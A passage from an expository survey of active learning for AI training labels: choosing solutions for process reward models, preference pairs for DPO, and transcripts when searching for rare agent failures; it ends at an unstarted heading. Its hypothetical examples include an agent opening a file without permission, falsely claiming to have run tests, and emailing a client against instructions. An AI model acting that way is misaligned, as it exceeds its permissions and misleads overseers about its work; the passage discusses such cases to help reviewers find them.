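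Repeatedly retraining the selector didn't help in the small experiment. Lightman and colleagues saw instability that they could not explain, and the resulting PRMs were no better than those trained on solutions chosen by a fixed selector. The human data collection had used ten rounds of retraining, but there is no evidence that this was worthwhile.

### ActPRM: labelling the uncertain solutions

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, select solutions without checking their answers. Their method, ActPRM, puts several small classifiers, called heads, on top of one shared language model, and each head predicts whether a step is correct. A solution is uncertain if either condition holds at any step up to the first predicted error:

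- the average prediction gives neither "correct" nor "wrong" a probability of at least 0.95
- the standard deviation between heads exceeds 0.005.

Using both conditions worked better than either alone. But because ActPRM selects solutions the model is uncertain about, it would skip the ten-step solution above if all heads gave every step 0.99, even though its answer is wrong. The OpenAI method targets wrong solutions like this one that the model scores highly.

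A language model, QwQ-32B, labelled the uncertain solutions, so ActPRM saves computation rather than human time. In a first test with 100,000 solutions, the researchers measured how well ActPRM found the first wrong step in ProcessBench, a set of solutions with known errors. With half the labels, ActPRM reached an F1 of 0.673, matching a model trained on all of them. It scored 3.3 points higher than random selection with the same number of labels.

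The researchers used the full-data run at its halfway point as the random baseline, since the pool was shuffled. An unfinished run may do worse than one planned for half the data, which would exaggerate the advantage of selection. They also used ProcessBench scores to pick the best of 12 threshold combinations, although most of the others beat the baseline too.

They then applied the filter to 1,061,763 new solutions and kept 563,030, or 53%. The final model reached 75.0% on ProcessBench. UniversalPRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best earlier models of similar size, had reached 74.3% and 73.5%. Duan and colleagues claim that ActPRM needed 20% of UniversalPRM's annotation cost and 6% of the Qwen model's. Both shares come from estimates of the tokens generated for labelling, which the published formulas allow us to recalculate:

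| Method | Solutions labelled | Tokens per solution | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPRM | 624,000 | 1,920 | 1.2 billion |
| ActPRM's pool, all labelled | 1,162,000 | 1,920 | 2.2 billion |
| UniversalPRM | 690,000 | 7,690 | 5.3 billion |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 860,000 | 24,000 | 20.7 billion |

The second row is a hypothetical estimate of the effort needed to label the whole pool. Selection roughly halved that effort. Labelling the whole pool would still have taken only 42% of the effort used for UniversalPRM and 11% of that used for the Qwen model, mostly because each solution took less effort to label. ActPRM used one judgement per solution, UniversalPRM used four, and the Qwen team used eight rollouts per step as well as a judgement. The models also learned from different problems and labels, so differences in their ProcessBench scores can't be attributed to selection alone.

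In another experiment, the researchers randomly sampled 256,000 solutions that had passed the filter and 256,000 from the entire pool. They used the same annotator for both sets and continued training from the same checkpoint. The filtered solutions gave consistently better results, even though about half of the random ones would also have passed the filter. This is good evidence that the filter helps, at least for a model that has already had one round of ActPRM training.

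The choice of problems may matter more than the choice of solutions. A model trained on 100,000 random solutions, each to a different problem, reached an F1 of 0.673, while one trained on OpenAI's human labels, which cover at most 12,000 problems, reached 0.575. Duan and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of problems, which would fit the earlier finding that repeated attempts at one task add less information. But the two sets of labels came from different annotators, so the comparison can't show that variety caused the difference.

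### OPV: experts on uncertain and confident cases

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used human experts on a large scale. Recent models write long reasoning with many false starts, so another model condensed each solution to its essential steps, about seven on average. The verifier then checked each summary several times, each time identifying the first wrong step or finding none.

Consistency is the share of readings that give the most common answer. If three of eight readings place the error at step 4, two place it at step 6, one places it at step 2 and two find no error, consistency is 3/8, or 0.375. Solutions with low consistency went to experts. The cutoff was 0.25 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, so this solution would have qualified only in the second.

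Low-consistency solutions made up 80% of each batch. The other 20% were chosen at random from solutions on which the verifier was consistent. Reviewing these random picks can uncover confident mistakes without an answer check, though less efficiently than with one. If 5% of the consistent verdicts are wrong, 200 such reviews will find about ten mistakes.

Three experts read each solution alongside a reference solution. The researchers kept a label only if all three found no error or at least two placed the first error within two steps of each other. Selecting uncertain cases probably increases the number that fail this test, and the researchers pay for those readings without getting a label.

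The project produced more than 40,000 annotated solutions. On its own benchmark, without reference answers, the starting model's F1 for separating correct from incorrect solutions was 75.5. The verifier scored 75.4 after the first stage, 79.0 after the second and 83.1 at the end. Each stage added labels and training, and the researchers compared OPV with other models and its own earlier versions, so these comparisons can't show how many labels selection saved over random sampling.

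OPV also helps to measure how often solutions with faulty reasoning pass an answer check. Wu and colleagues applied it to 674,000 mathematics solutions in a dataset whose creators had checked only the final answers. OPV flagged 53,700, and experts upheld 44 of the 50 flags they examined. At that rate, about 7% of the solutions have faulty reasoning. A method that selects only solutions with wrong answers would not send these to a reviewer.

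### Later comparisons with random selection

Two studies from 2026 report very different savings in labels. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for failures in systems run jointly by people and AI, includes a simulation on 1,342 traces in which a classifier had to identify where a failure arose, who caused it and how. Selecting by entropy took 300 labels to reach a score of 0.65, while random selection took 400, an efficiency of 1.33×. This result is averaged over three runs and was measured only at fixed steps in the number of labels.

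*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training on a selected 10% of solutions can match or beat training on the full set. The selection score is calculated from existing rollout labels and favours solutions that have reliable labels and a mixture of correct and incorrect steps. The method therefore reduces training time but not labelling. Randomly discarding most of the solutions also did little harm, so almost any selection method would look good if it were compared only with the full dataset.

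### When there is no answer to check

A proof has no final number that a program can check, and a right answer wouldn't show that the argument was sound. Researchers have tried several substitutes for checking the final answer.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sent proofs to mathematicians when repeated automatic verdicts disagreed. This produced about 2,000 expert annotations, mostly of faulty proofs. Training on them directly could have made the verifier reject too many proofs, so the team had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, which added about 1,200 correct examples. The experts also kept reading after the first error, because an early error may be easy to fix while a later gap invalidates the proof.

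In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had experts score randomly sampled proofs. Later, a verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further model calls checked whether the errors it reported were real. If these checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine error, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

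This process relies on repetition to find subtle errors. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 57% with eight analyses and 99.9% with 64. But analyses by one model can all miss the same flaw, and the proof then enters the training data as correct without human review. On the expert-labelled proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9%. Those proofs were chosen to be hard to judge, so the rates on ordinary proofs are probably higher. Random audits of accepted proofs, like OPV's 20% audit, would help to find flaws that all the analyses miss.

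*LeanPRM* (2026) has a model write each proof twice, in ordinary language and in Lean, a language in which a program can check every inference. Lean supplied labels for 152,000 steps without human annotators. A small verifier trained on these labels labelled steps in held-out proofs with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% after training on OpenAI's human labels. The Lean-trained verifier also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. Labels can be wrong when the two versions of a proof don't match, since a mistake in the Lean version doesn't always mean that the ordinary proof is wrong.

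*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes several methods for producing proofs that are likely to contain errors, such as hiding key steps of a reference proof and having a model fill them in. People check how reliable the labels are for each method instead of reading every proof. Like sampling a neighbourhood, this saves a lot of reading but can miss exceptions within a group.

A substitute check can make many mistakes and still be useful for selection, because a reviewer supplies the final label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 highly rated solutions are wrong. A check that flags 80% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the correct ones will flag about 88, of which 40 are wrong. Reviewers would then find an error in 46% of the flagged solutions, compared with 5% of randomly chosen ones. Using the flags directly as training labels would mark about 48 correct solutions as wrong.

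For agent transcripts, a test suite or a check of the final database could play the role of the final-answer check. Reviewers would read runs that the reward model rated highly but that failed the check. This would miss a run in which the agent passes every test after reading a file it had no permission to open, just as checking final answers misses solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

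## Choosing response pairs and episode clips for preference labels

Many outputs don't clearly pass or fail. Two summaries may both be acceptable even though most readers prefer one, so developers often ask reviewers which of two outputs is better. There are far more pairs than outputs. Fifty attempts at one task form 1,225 pairs, and 200 such tasks form 245,000. Each comparison also takes longer because the reviewer has to read both outputs, so reviewers with time to read 200 transcripts can make only about 100 comparisons.

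### From comparisons to rewards and policies

The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that every output has a hidden reward and that a reviewer's choice depends on the gap between two rewards:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

A reward gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.94 gives 95%. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can only measure differences between rewards.

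To train a reward model, developers usually replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single score. If they train only this layer, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the output's embedding. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that training is then a logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. The embedding has 4,096 numbers in one 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A hundred comparisons can provide information about at most 100 of the 4,096 directions, so the developer also needs a rule such as preferring small weights.

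*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It calculates rewards from the policy itself:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability of the response under the policy ÷ its probability under a reference model)

The reference model is usually a copy of the policy from before DPO training, and β controls how close the policy stays to it. With β = 0.2, a response that has become 148 times as likely has an implicit reward of 1. Training increases the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair is a tie.

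Responses are *on-policy* if the current version of the policy generated them. *Online DPO* repeatedly generates on-policy responses, collects labels for some pairs and updates the policy. Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs, whose responses may come from other models.

### Episode clips and disagreement

Researchers tried to choose which questions to ask people even in early work on learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They showed people two clips at a time, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They fitted several reward models to the answers by applying the Bradley–Terry model to each clip's total predicted reward.

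To choose which clips people would compare next, they drew many pairs and kept those on which the reward models' predictions varied most. This is query by committee applied to reward models. The method would skip a pair if every model predicted a tie, because the predictions would agree.

The researchers also tested choosing questions at random, using labels that a program calculated from the true reward instead of human labels. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement, which they had described as a crude approximation to the value of a question, did worse than choosing at random.

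*B-Pref*, a later benchmark published by Lee, Smith and colleagues in 2021, had results more favourable to selection. It compared ways of choosing clips for robot-control tasks, again without human labellers. The labels came from simulated teachers, some of which made mistakes or skipped questions. Choosing clips by disagreement or entropy did better than choosing at random, while coverage methods gave no improvement and took longer to run.

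### How much a comparison reveals about the rewards

For a reward model with one trainable layer, the developer can calculate how much each comparison narrows down the weights:

1. Let *z* be the embedding of response A minus that of response B. The reward gap is the sum of the numbers in *z* multiplied by the weights, and *p* is the resulting probability that A wins.
2. Let *y* be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is (*y* − *p*)*z*.
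3. The average of (*y* − *p*)² is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The comparison therefore contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*zz*ᵀ to the *Fisher information*, a matrix that measures how precisely the labels determine the weights.
4. Contributions from independent comparisons add up to a matrix *H*.
5. The likely values of the weights form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1 ÷ √det *H*. A *D-optimal* design chooses comparisons that make det *H* as large as possible and the ellipsoid as small as possible.

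Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × *z*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*z*

A greedy method picks the pair with the largest *p*(1 − *p*) × *z*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*z*, where *z*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*z* is the variance of the estimated reward gap. Until there are enough labels to make *H* invertible, the developer can add a small constant to its diagonal.

*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a near-tie with a win probability of 0.5 and 0.0475 for a pair that A wins 95% of the time. If the embedding differences are the same, one label for the near-tie is worth about 5.3 labels for the lopsided pair.

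But the embedding differences are rarely the same. Two almost identical responses also have a win probability near 50%, but comparing them provides almost no information because *z* is close to zero. Suppose responses differ in only one feature, whose weight is 1. A pair with a difference of 0.1 has a win probability of 52% and contributes 0.0025 to the information. A pair with a difference of 2.4 has a win probability of 92% and contributes 0.44, about 175 times as much.

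The model's estimates may also be more certain for some features than for others. Suppose *H* has diagonal entries of 10 for length and 1 for accuracy, and its off-diagonal entries are zero. A near-tie between responses that differ by one unit of length scores 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.025. A pair that differs by one unit of accuracy, with one response predicted to win 95% of the time, scores 0.0475 ÷ 1 = 0.0475, so D-optimal selection ranks it higher.

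### Which pairs to label

Researchers disagree about whether to label near-ties, pairs that differ greatly in quality, or pairs where the model is confident but may be wrong.

**Near-ties.** Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want the reward model to predict the preferred response in every pair. For this aim, the precise size of a gap doesn't matter once its sign is clear. They criticise D-optimal and similar designs for considering only how uncertain a gap is, and not whether it could be zero. Their greedy method chooses the pair with the largest value of

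half-width of the confidence interval for the gap − size of the estimated gap

Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. A method that chooses the pair with the widest interval would label the first pair again, although its gap is almost certainly positive. Zhao and Jun's method scores the pairs at −1 and 0.8, so it picks the second.

The saving can be large in theory. In one example, *d* unrelated pairs all have a gap of 1 except the last, which has a small gap ε. Spreading labels evenly takes on the order of *d*/ε² labels, while the greedy method takes on the order of *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

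However, getting every pair right can use many labels on choices that hardly matter. A gap of 0.1 means that the better response wins 52.5% of the time. If no other pair provides information about this gap, finding the winner with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 independent labels, even though a policy that produced the worse response would lose very little.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, choose pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. They expect some of the policy's confident predictions to be wrong, and wrong predictions lead to larger DPO updates. DPO weights each update by the chance of winning that the policy gave the losing response. If the policy gives A a 95% chance of winning, the weight is 0.95 if B wins and 0.05 if A wins.

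**Large differences in quality.** In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also choose pairs with a large quality gap, but they use a separate reward model to predict the gap. They argue that comparing a good response with a poor one gives a less noisy training signal than comparing two good ones.

The two large-gap methods select very different pairs. To see why, let *p* be the policy's probability that A wins and *q* the share of reviewers who choose A. A win for A pushes the policy towards A with weight 1 − *p*, and a win for B pushes it towards B with weight *p*. The average push towards A is

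*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*

| Pair | Policy's probability for A | Reviewers who choose A | Average push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tie | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| Clear difference, not yet learned | 0.50 | 95% | 0.45 |
| Clear difference, already learned | 0.95 | 95% | 0 |
| Confident mistake | 0.95 | 5% | −0.90 |

Labels for a true tie give information about the rewards but push the policy in opposite directions, so on average they don't change it. Since DPO starts with a probability of 0.5 for every pair, Melikidze and colleagues mostly choose pairs with a clear difference that the policy has not yet learned. Muldrew and colleagues' method finds the pairs in the last two rows but can't tell which row a pair belongs to before it is labelled.

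Looking for confident mistakes is therefore worthwhile only if the policy makes them often enough. If reviewers always agree with one another, a pair that the policy considers a tie gives a push of 0.5. A pair at 0.95 gives 0.95 if the policy is wrong and 0.05 if it is right, so the average exceeds 0.5 only if the policy is wrong about such pairs more than half the time. The required error rate is lower if reviewers also consider many of the policy's ties to be ties.

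Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, apply a similar idea to choosing prompts. They generate several responses to each prompt, use a reward model to estimate the probability that each response beats each of the others, and calculate the variance of those probabilities. For example, if four responses to a prompt all have the same reward, the variance is zero. If two have a reward of 0 and two have a reward of 3, it is 0.14.

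Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so a variance 100 times smaller lowers the limit by a factor of only 4.6. The basic theorem calculates the variance from the policy's implicit rewards, which are all zero at the start. Taken literally, the theorem would rule out any update then, although a clear preference does change the policy. Their practical method avoids this by using a separate reward model.

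### ActiveDPO and response length

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, extend the D-optimal approach to a policy that trains more than its last layer. In place of embeddings, they use gradients, which show how changing the policy's parameters would change the implicit reward of a response. The score for a pair is

√(*g*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*g*), where *g* = gradient for A − gradient for B

*V* sums *gg*ᵀ over the pairs already chosen, so the score is high for pairs that would change the policy in new directions. Unlike the D-optimal rule, it has no *p*(1 − *p*) factor, so it doesn't directly favour near-ties.

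The method updates *V* after every choice, even within a batch. If *V* starts at 1 in some direction, a pair whose difference has length 1 in that direction scores 1. After the method selects that pair, an exact copy scores 0.71. The copy can still enter the batch if the other pairs score lower.

A full gradient would be as large as the model, so Lin and colleagues calculate gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Smaller vectors gave worse results, and larger ones gave no improvement.

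The length of a response also affects the length of its gradient, so the score could favour pairs because of their word counts. The method corrects for this by scaling every gradient to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose the gradients for one pair are (10, 0) and (6, 0), and those for another are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without scaling, the differences have lengths 4 and 1.41, so the rule picks the first pair, although both its gradients point in the same direction. With scaling, the lengths are 0 and 1.41, so the rule picks the second.

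The correction improved results on long answers to questions but made little difference on summaries, which vary less in length. In one passage, Lin and colleagues expect the uncorrected score to favour shorter responses, but in another they write that it favours longer ones.

### ActiveUltraFeedback's one-sixth

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models from 12 families answer each of about 60,000 prompts. Their system chose two answers per prompt, and a language model scored both in place of a person. The system updated its reward estimates after each batch. Every prompt received a label, so the experiment tested how to choose which answers to compare, not which prompts to use.

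DeltaUCB and DRTS are two proposed methods for selecting response pairs. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward. If the rewards of three answers are estimated at 3 ± 1, 0 ± 0.5 and 0.5 ± 2, the largest plausible gap is 5.5, between the first answer at 4 and the third at −1.5. DRTS draws a random reward for each answer from its range of plausible values and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest.

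The researchers used each set of pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on scales from 0 to 1. They count differences of at least 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as significant.

| Pair chosen for each prompt | Answers scored per prompt | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
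|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Labeling the most uncertain comparisons produced a reward model at least as good as labeling random ones, but a worse policy. This fits the distinction between learning the rewards and changing the policy.

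The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough applies to DPO. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full original dataset. More than half of DRTS's DPO advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

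The last row makes the benefit of active learning less certain. The method there always pairs a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 0.6-billion one and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This gave the highest DPO average without any labels. Much of the gain in DPO may therefore come from pairing strong answers with weak ones, which a developer can do without estimating uncertainty. But the fixed pair produced a poor reward model, and its advantage disappeared with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best with both.

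Guo and colleagues also report that favouring clear differences greatly reduces the training data needed. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance gave better results than training on the whole dataset. They describe the dataset's labels as human, but according to Melikidze and colleagues, a model produced them. High-variance prompts also did better than random ones in Guo and colleagues' other experiments, where a reward model supplied the labels.

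### Opposite results for the policy's own gap

Muldrew and colleagues tested their method on two small models, with 774 and 805 million parameters. One completed film reviews and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 chose the preferred response in each training pair and also judged the results. The researchers repeated each experiment nine times and measured how often the trained model's output beat a reference, which was the starting model's output for reviews and a human summary for Reddit posts.

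| Task | Labels | Random | Largest gap | High entropy, then largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On reviews, the combined method did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768, making it about 1.5 times as label-efficient. There was no clear difference between the two over the first 128 labels, as expected, because the initial policy's implicit rewards are all zero.

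*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined method on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The experiments used online DPO for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and each was repeated three times. Reward models or GPT-5 models labelled the pairs, and the same judge then compared the trained policy with its starting version.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, including all six that used GPT-5 models. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, for example, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after training on actively selected pairs. With GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 55% of comparisons against its starting version after random selection and 49% after active selection.

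Each cycle of choosing and training also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds compared with 9. That is a serious drawback if a model supplies the labels. If a person supplies them and needs a minute to compare two responses, the extra time equals about three comparisons.

Active selection did seem to prevent some collapses, in which a policy lost much of its general ability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with the Beaver reward model, its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with random selection and rose by 0.1 with active selection. With another reward model, DeBERTa, it fell by 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with active selection. The drops varied widely between runs, and judging by the Beaver figures, only one of the three runs with random selection seems to have collapsed.

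Active selection did not consistently prevent large drops in accuracy. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. One of those three was Llama-3.2-3B trained on general instructions with DeBERTa, where random selection caused no such drop.

Win rates did not reveal these collapses. One Gemma-2B policy trained with Beaver eventually gave empty responses to all 16 prompts in a sample, yet its win rate as judged by Beaver was above 70%. High win rates from the reward models are therefore weak evidence for either selection method.

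Lin and colleagues' results fall between those of these two studies. In every round, they generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 50 of the 3,000 resulting pairs to label. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the final policies. Their method, ActiveDPO, generally earned higher rewards than random selection on three models and two tasks, although in one case the two were close by the last round. Muldrew and colleagues' method did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that pairs with large gaps reveal mistakes early in training but later mostly contain preferences the policy has already learned.

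This could explain much of the difference between Muldrew and colleagues' results and those of Oh and colleagues. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues' settings imply about 10,000 per run. On film reviews, the largest-gap method's advantage over random selection had already shrunk from six points at 256 labels to two at 768, but on summaries it grew from one point to four. The models and judges also differed, so the number of labels may not be the only cause.

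### Comparing the evidence

| Study | Who labelled the pairs | Who wrote the responses | How the study measured success | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | People | Fixed dataset | Predicting human choices | Better |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | Current policy | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Better |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model | Current policy | Score from the same reward model | Better |
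| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | 30 other models | Benchmarks | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models or GPT-5 models | Current policy | Win rate from the same judge | No consistent gain |

Oh and colleagues' findings are compatible with *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Oh and colleagues chose pairs by the policy's own gap, while Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also drew responses from 30 models of very different sizes, so a selection method could usually find one much better answer and one much worse. On-policy responses come from a single model and are likely to be closer in quality, which leaves less to gain from choosing between pairs. Nobody has tested DRTS or DeltaUCB in Oh and colleagues' setting.

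The only experiment in the table with human labels tested reward models, not policies. Zhao and Jun used existing comparisons of chatbot responses, with fixed embeddings and batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their method predicted held-out human choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved more slowly, while selecting pairs with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and caught up.

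They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models, not people, rated the picks. Those made using Zhao and Jun's method scored higher than those from all the alternatives, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

Choosing only near-ties can still fail badly. Zhao and Jun created an artificial pool of 100 pairs, including 40 near-ties that all differed in nearly the same way. A method that selected pairs with the smallest estimated gap mostly chose these near-ties and left many easy pairs uncertain. It did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

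### Choosing who compares a pair

The best annotator can depend on the pair. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in 2024, extends D-optimal design to annotators with different levels of expertise. One way to model expertise is to multiply the reward gap by a number λ, so that a larger λ means more consistent choices:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ × gap))

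The information from a label is then λ²*p*(1 − *p*)*zz*ᵀ. On a near-tie, an expert with λ = 2 provides four times as much information as an ordinary annotator with λ = 1, so a developer who wants to estimate rewards could pay the expert up to four times as much per label. On a pair with a gap of 2.94, the ordinary annotator chooses the better response 95% of the time and the expert 99.7%. The expert's label adds little there and costs more, so it makes sense to send near-ties to experts and clear cases to other annotators.

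The calculation assumes that the developer knows each annotator's λ. The developer can estimate it from a few pairs that everyone labels, but these use part of the budget. Annotators should also be able to answer "no difference", because a forced choice between equal responses adds noise.

Model annotators vary in consistency too. Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times for more than 90% of the pairs, but GPT-3.5 did so for only about 60%, close to the 50% expected from random answers. They therefore chose GPT-4, despite its higher cost.

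A model can label pairs consistently and still disagree with people. For example, it may always choose the longer response when two are nearly tied, and the reward model would then learn to favor length as if people did. Selecting near-ties would produce many such labels. The developer can check for this by having people compare 30 of the selected pairs and 30 random ones without seeing the model's choices. If people disagree with the model much more often on the selected pairs, people should label those pairs instead of the model.

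## Finding rare failures in agent transcripts

Most of the methods so far use labels to improve a model. A developer who wants failures for engineers to study and fix needs the labels themselves. Reviewing a transcript that barely passes may improve a classifier's decision boundary, but it gives the engineers no failure to fix.

Three measures describe how well a search is going:

- *Yield* is the share of reviewed items that are useful, which here means the share that fail.
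- *Recall* is the share of all the failures in the pool that reviewers have found.
- *Rank of the first hit* is the number of reviews it takes to reach the first failure.

Suppose 100 of the developer's 10,000 transcripts, or 1%, are failures. A random sample of 200 contains two failures on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Its expected yield is 1% and its expected recall is 2%. If all the transcripts are put in random order, the first failure comes at rank 99 on average.

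The measures can rank search methods differently. A keyword search might find a failure on the first review and no others in the next 199. Its first-hit rank is perfect, but its yield is 0.5%, half that of random sampling. A classifier might take 30 reviews to reach its first failure but find 40 in all 200, for a yield of 20% and a recall of 40%. None of the measures shows how many distinct problems those 40 failures represent.

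### Reviewing the most likely failures

In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012), Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues define *active search* as finding the members of one important class as quickly as possible. They argue that the usual active learning strategies don't suit this task because they are designed to produce an accurate model.

The simplest search rule is to review the items most likely to belong to the target class, in this case failures. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) calls this rule "most-likely positive". Suppose a classifier gives 20 transcripts a failure probability of 0.95 and another 20 a probability of 0.5. If the probabilities are accurate, the first group contains about 19 failures and the second about ten. The most-likely-positive rule selects the first group, while uncertainty sampling selects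 the second. Early in a search for rare failures, though, the classifier may not give any transcript a probability above 0.5. The two rules then select the same transcripts, because the most uncertain ones are also the most likely failures.

Always reviewing the transcript most likely to fail can find fewer failures overall. Suppose ten reviews are left, and many unrelated transcripts each have a 30% chance of failing. There is also a group of 20 near-copies that either all fail, with a 10% chance, or all pass. Ten reviews of unrelated transcripts find three failures on average. If reviewers try one near-copy first and it fails, they can review nine more and find ten failures in total. If it passes, they can spend the other nine reviews on unrelated transcripts and find 2.7 failures on average. The overall average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2.7, or about 3.4. With fewer than four reviews left, trying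 a near-copy first is no longer worthwhile.

Garnett and colleagues prove that a short-sighted policy can do arbitrarily worse than one that looks only slightly further ahead. But the time needed to compute the best policy grows exponentially with the number of unlabelled items. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best policy's expected finds. Its proposed method approximates the best policy by accounting for how each label would affect later choices, so the balance between exploring and collecting likely failures depends on how many reviews are left.

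### Starting from known failures

A developer who has found a few failures can look at the transcripts most similar to them. Jiang and Rostamizadeh (2021), in *Active Covering*, study how to label every member of a class with as few reviews as possible. In the running example, their method works like this:

1. Reviewers label a random sample of, say, 100 transcripts.
2. The method finds the unlabelled transcript closest to any known failure.
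3. Reviewers label it. If it fails, it joins the known failures.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out.

Each new failure becomes a starting point, so the search can follow a group of failures across the embedding. A simpler version ranks the pool once, by distance to the failures in the random sample. Jiang and Rostamizadeh compare both with an ideal reviewer who knows where failures can occur and reviews only the items in those areas. For *n* items in *D* dimensions, the number of extra reviews grows as *n*^(*D*/(*D* + 1)) for the simpler version and *n*^((*D* − 1)/*D*) for the full method. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 10,000 items and two dimensions, the simpler version needs about 460 extra reviews and the full method about 100. With ten dimensions, they need about 4,300 and 4,000, so updating the search after every label hardly helps.

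The guarantee assumes that the random sample contains a failure from every separate group of failures. If a share *p* of items fail, 95% confidence requires, among other conditions, a sample of at least 2 ln(40) ÷ *p*² items. At a 1% failure rate, that is about 74,000 transcripts, seven times the size of the pool.

With 100 random reviews, the method will probably miss whole groups of failures. Suppose the 100 failures consist of 60 runs in which the agent claims to have run tests it never ran, 30 in which it edits the wrong file and ten in which it emails a client against instructions. The random sample has a 45% chance of including a false test claim, a 26% chance of including a wrong edit and a 10% chance of including a forbidden email. It also has a 37% chance of including no failures, in which case step 2 has no examples to start from.

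In experiments on six sets of images, the method did better than every alternative for all 26 letters and all ten handwritten digits, but it was among the best for only six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. On one of those classes, the share of targets found, averaged over the whole search, was 52%, compared with about 50% for random reviewing. The experiments were also easier to start than a search for rare failures, because in a set with ten equally common classes, the initial 100 labels included about ten examples of the target, compared with about one at a 1% failure rate.

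### Recall in legal document review

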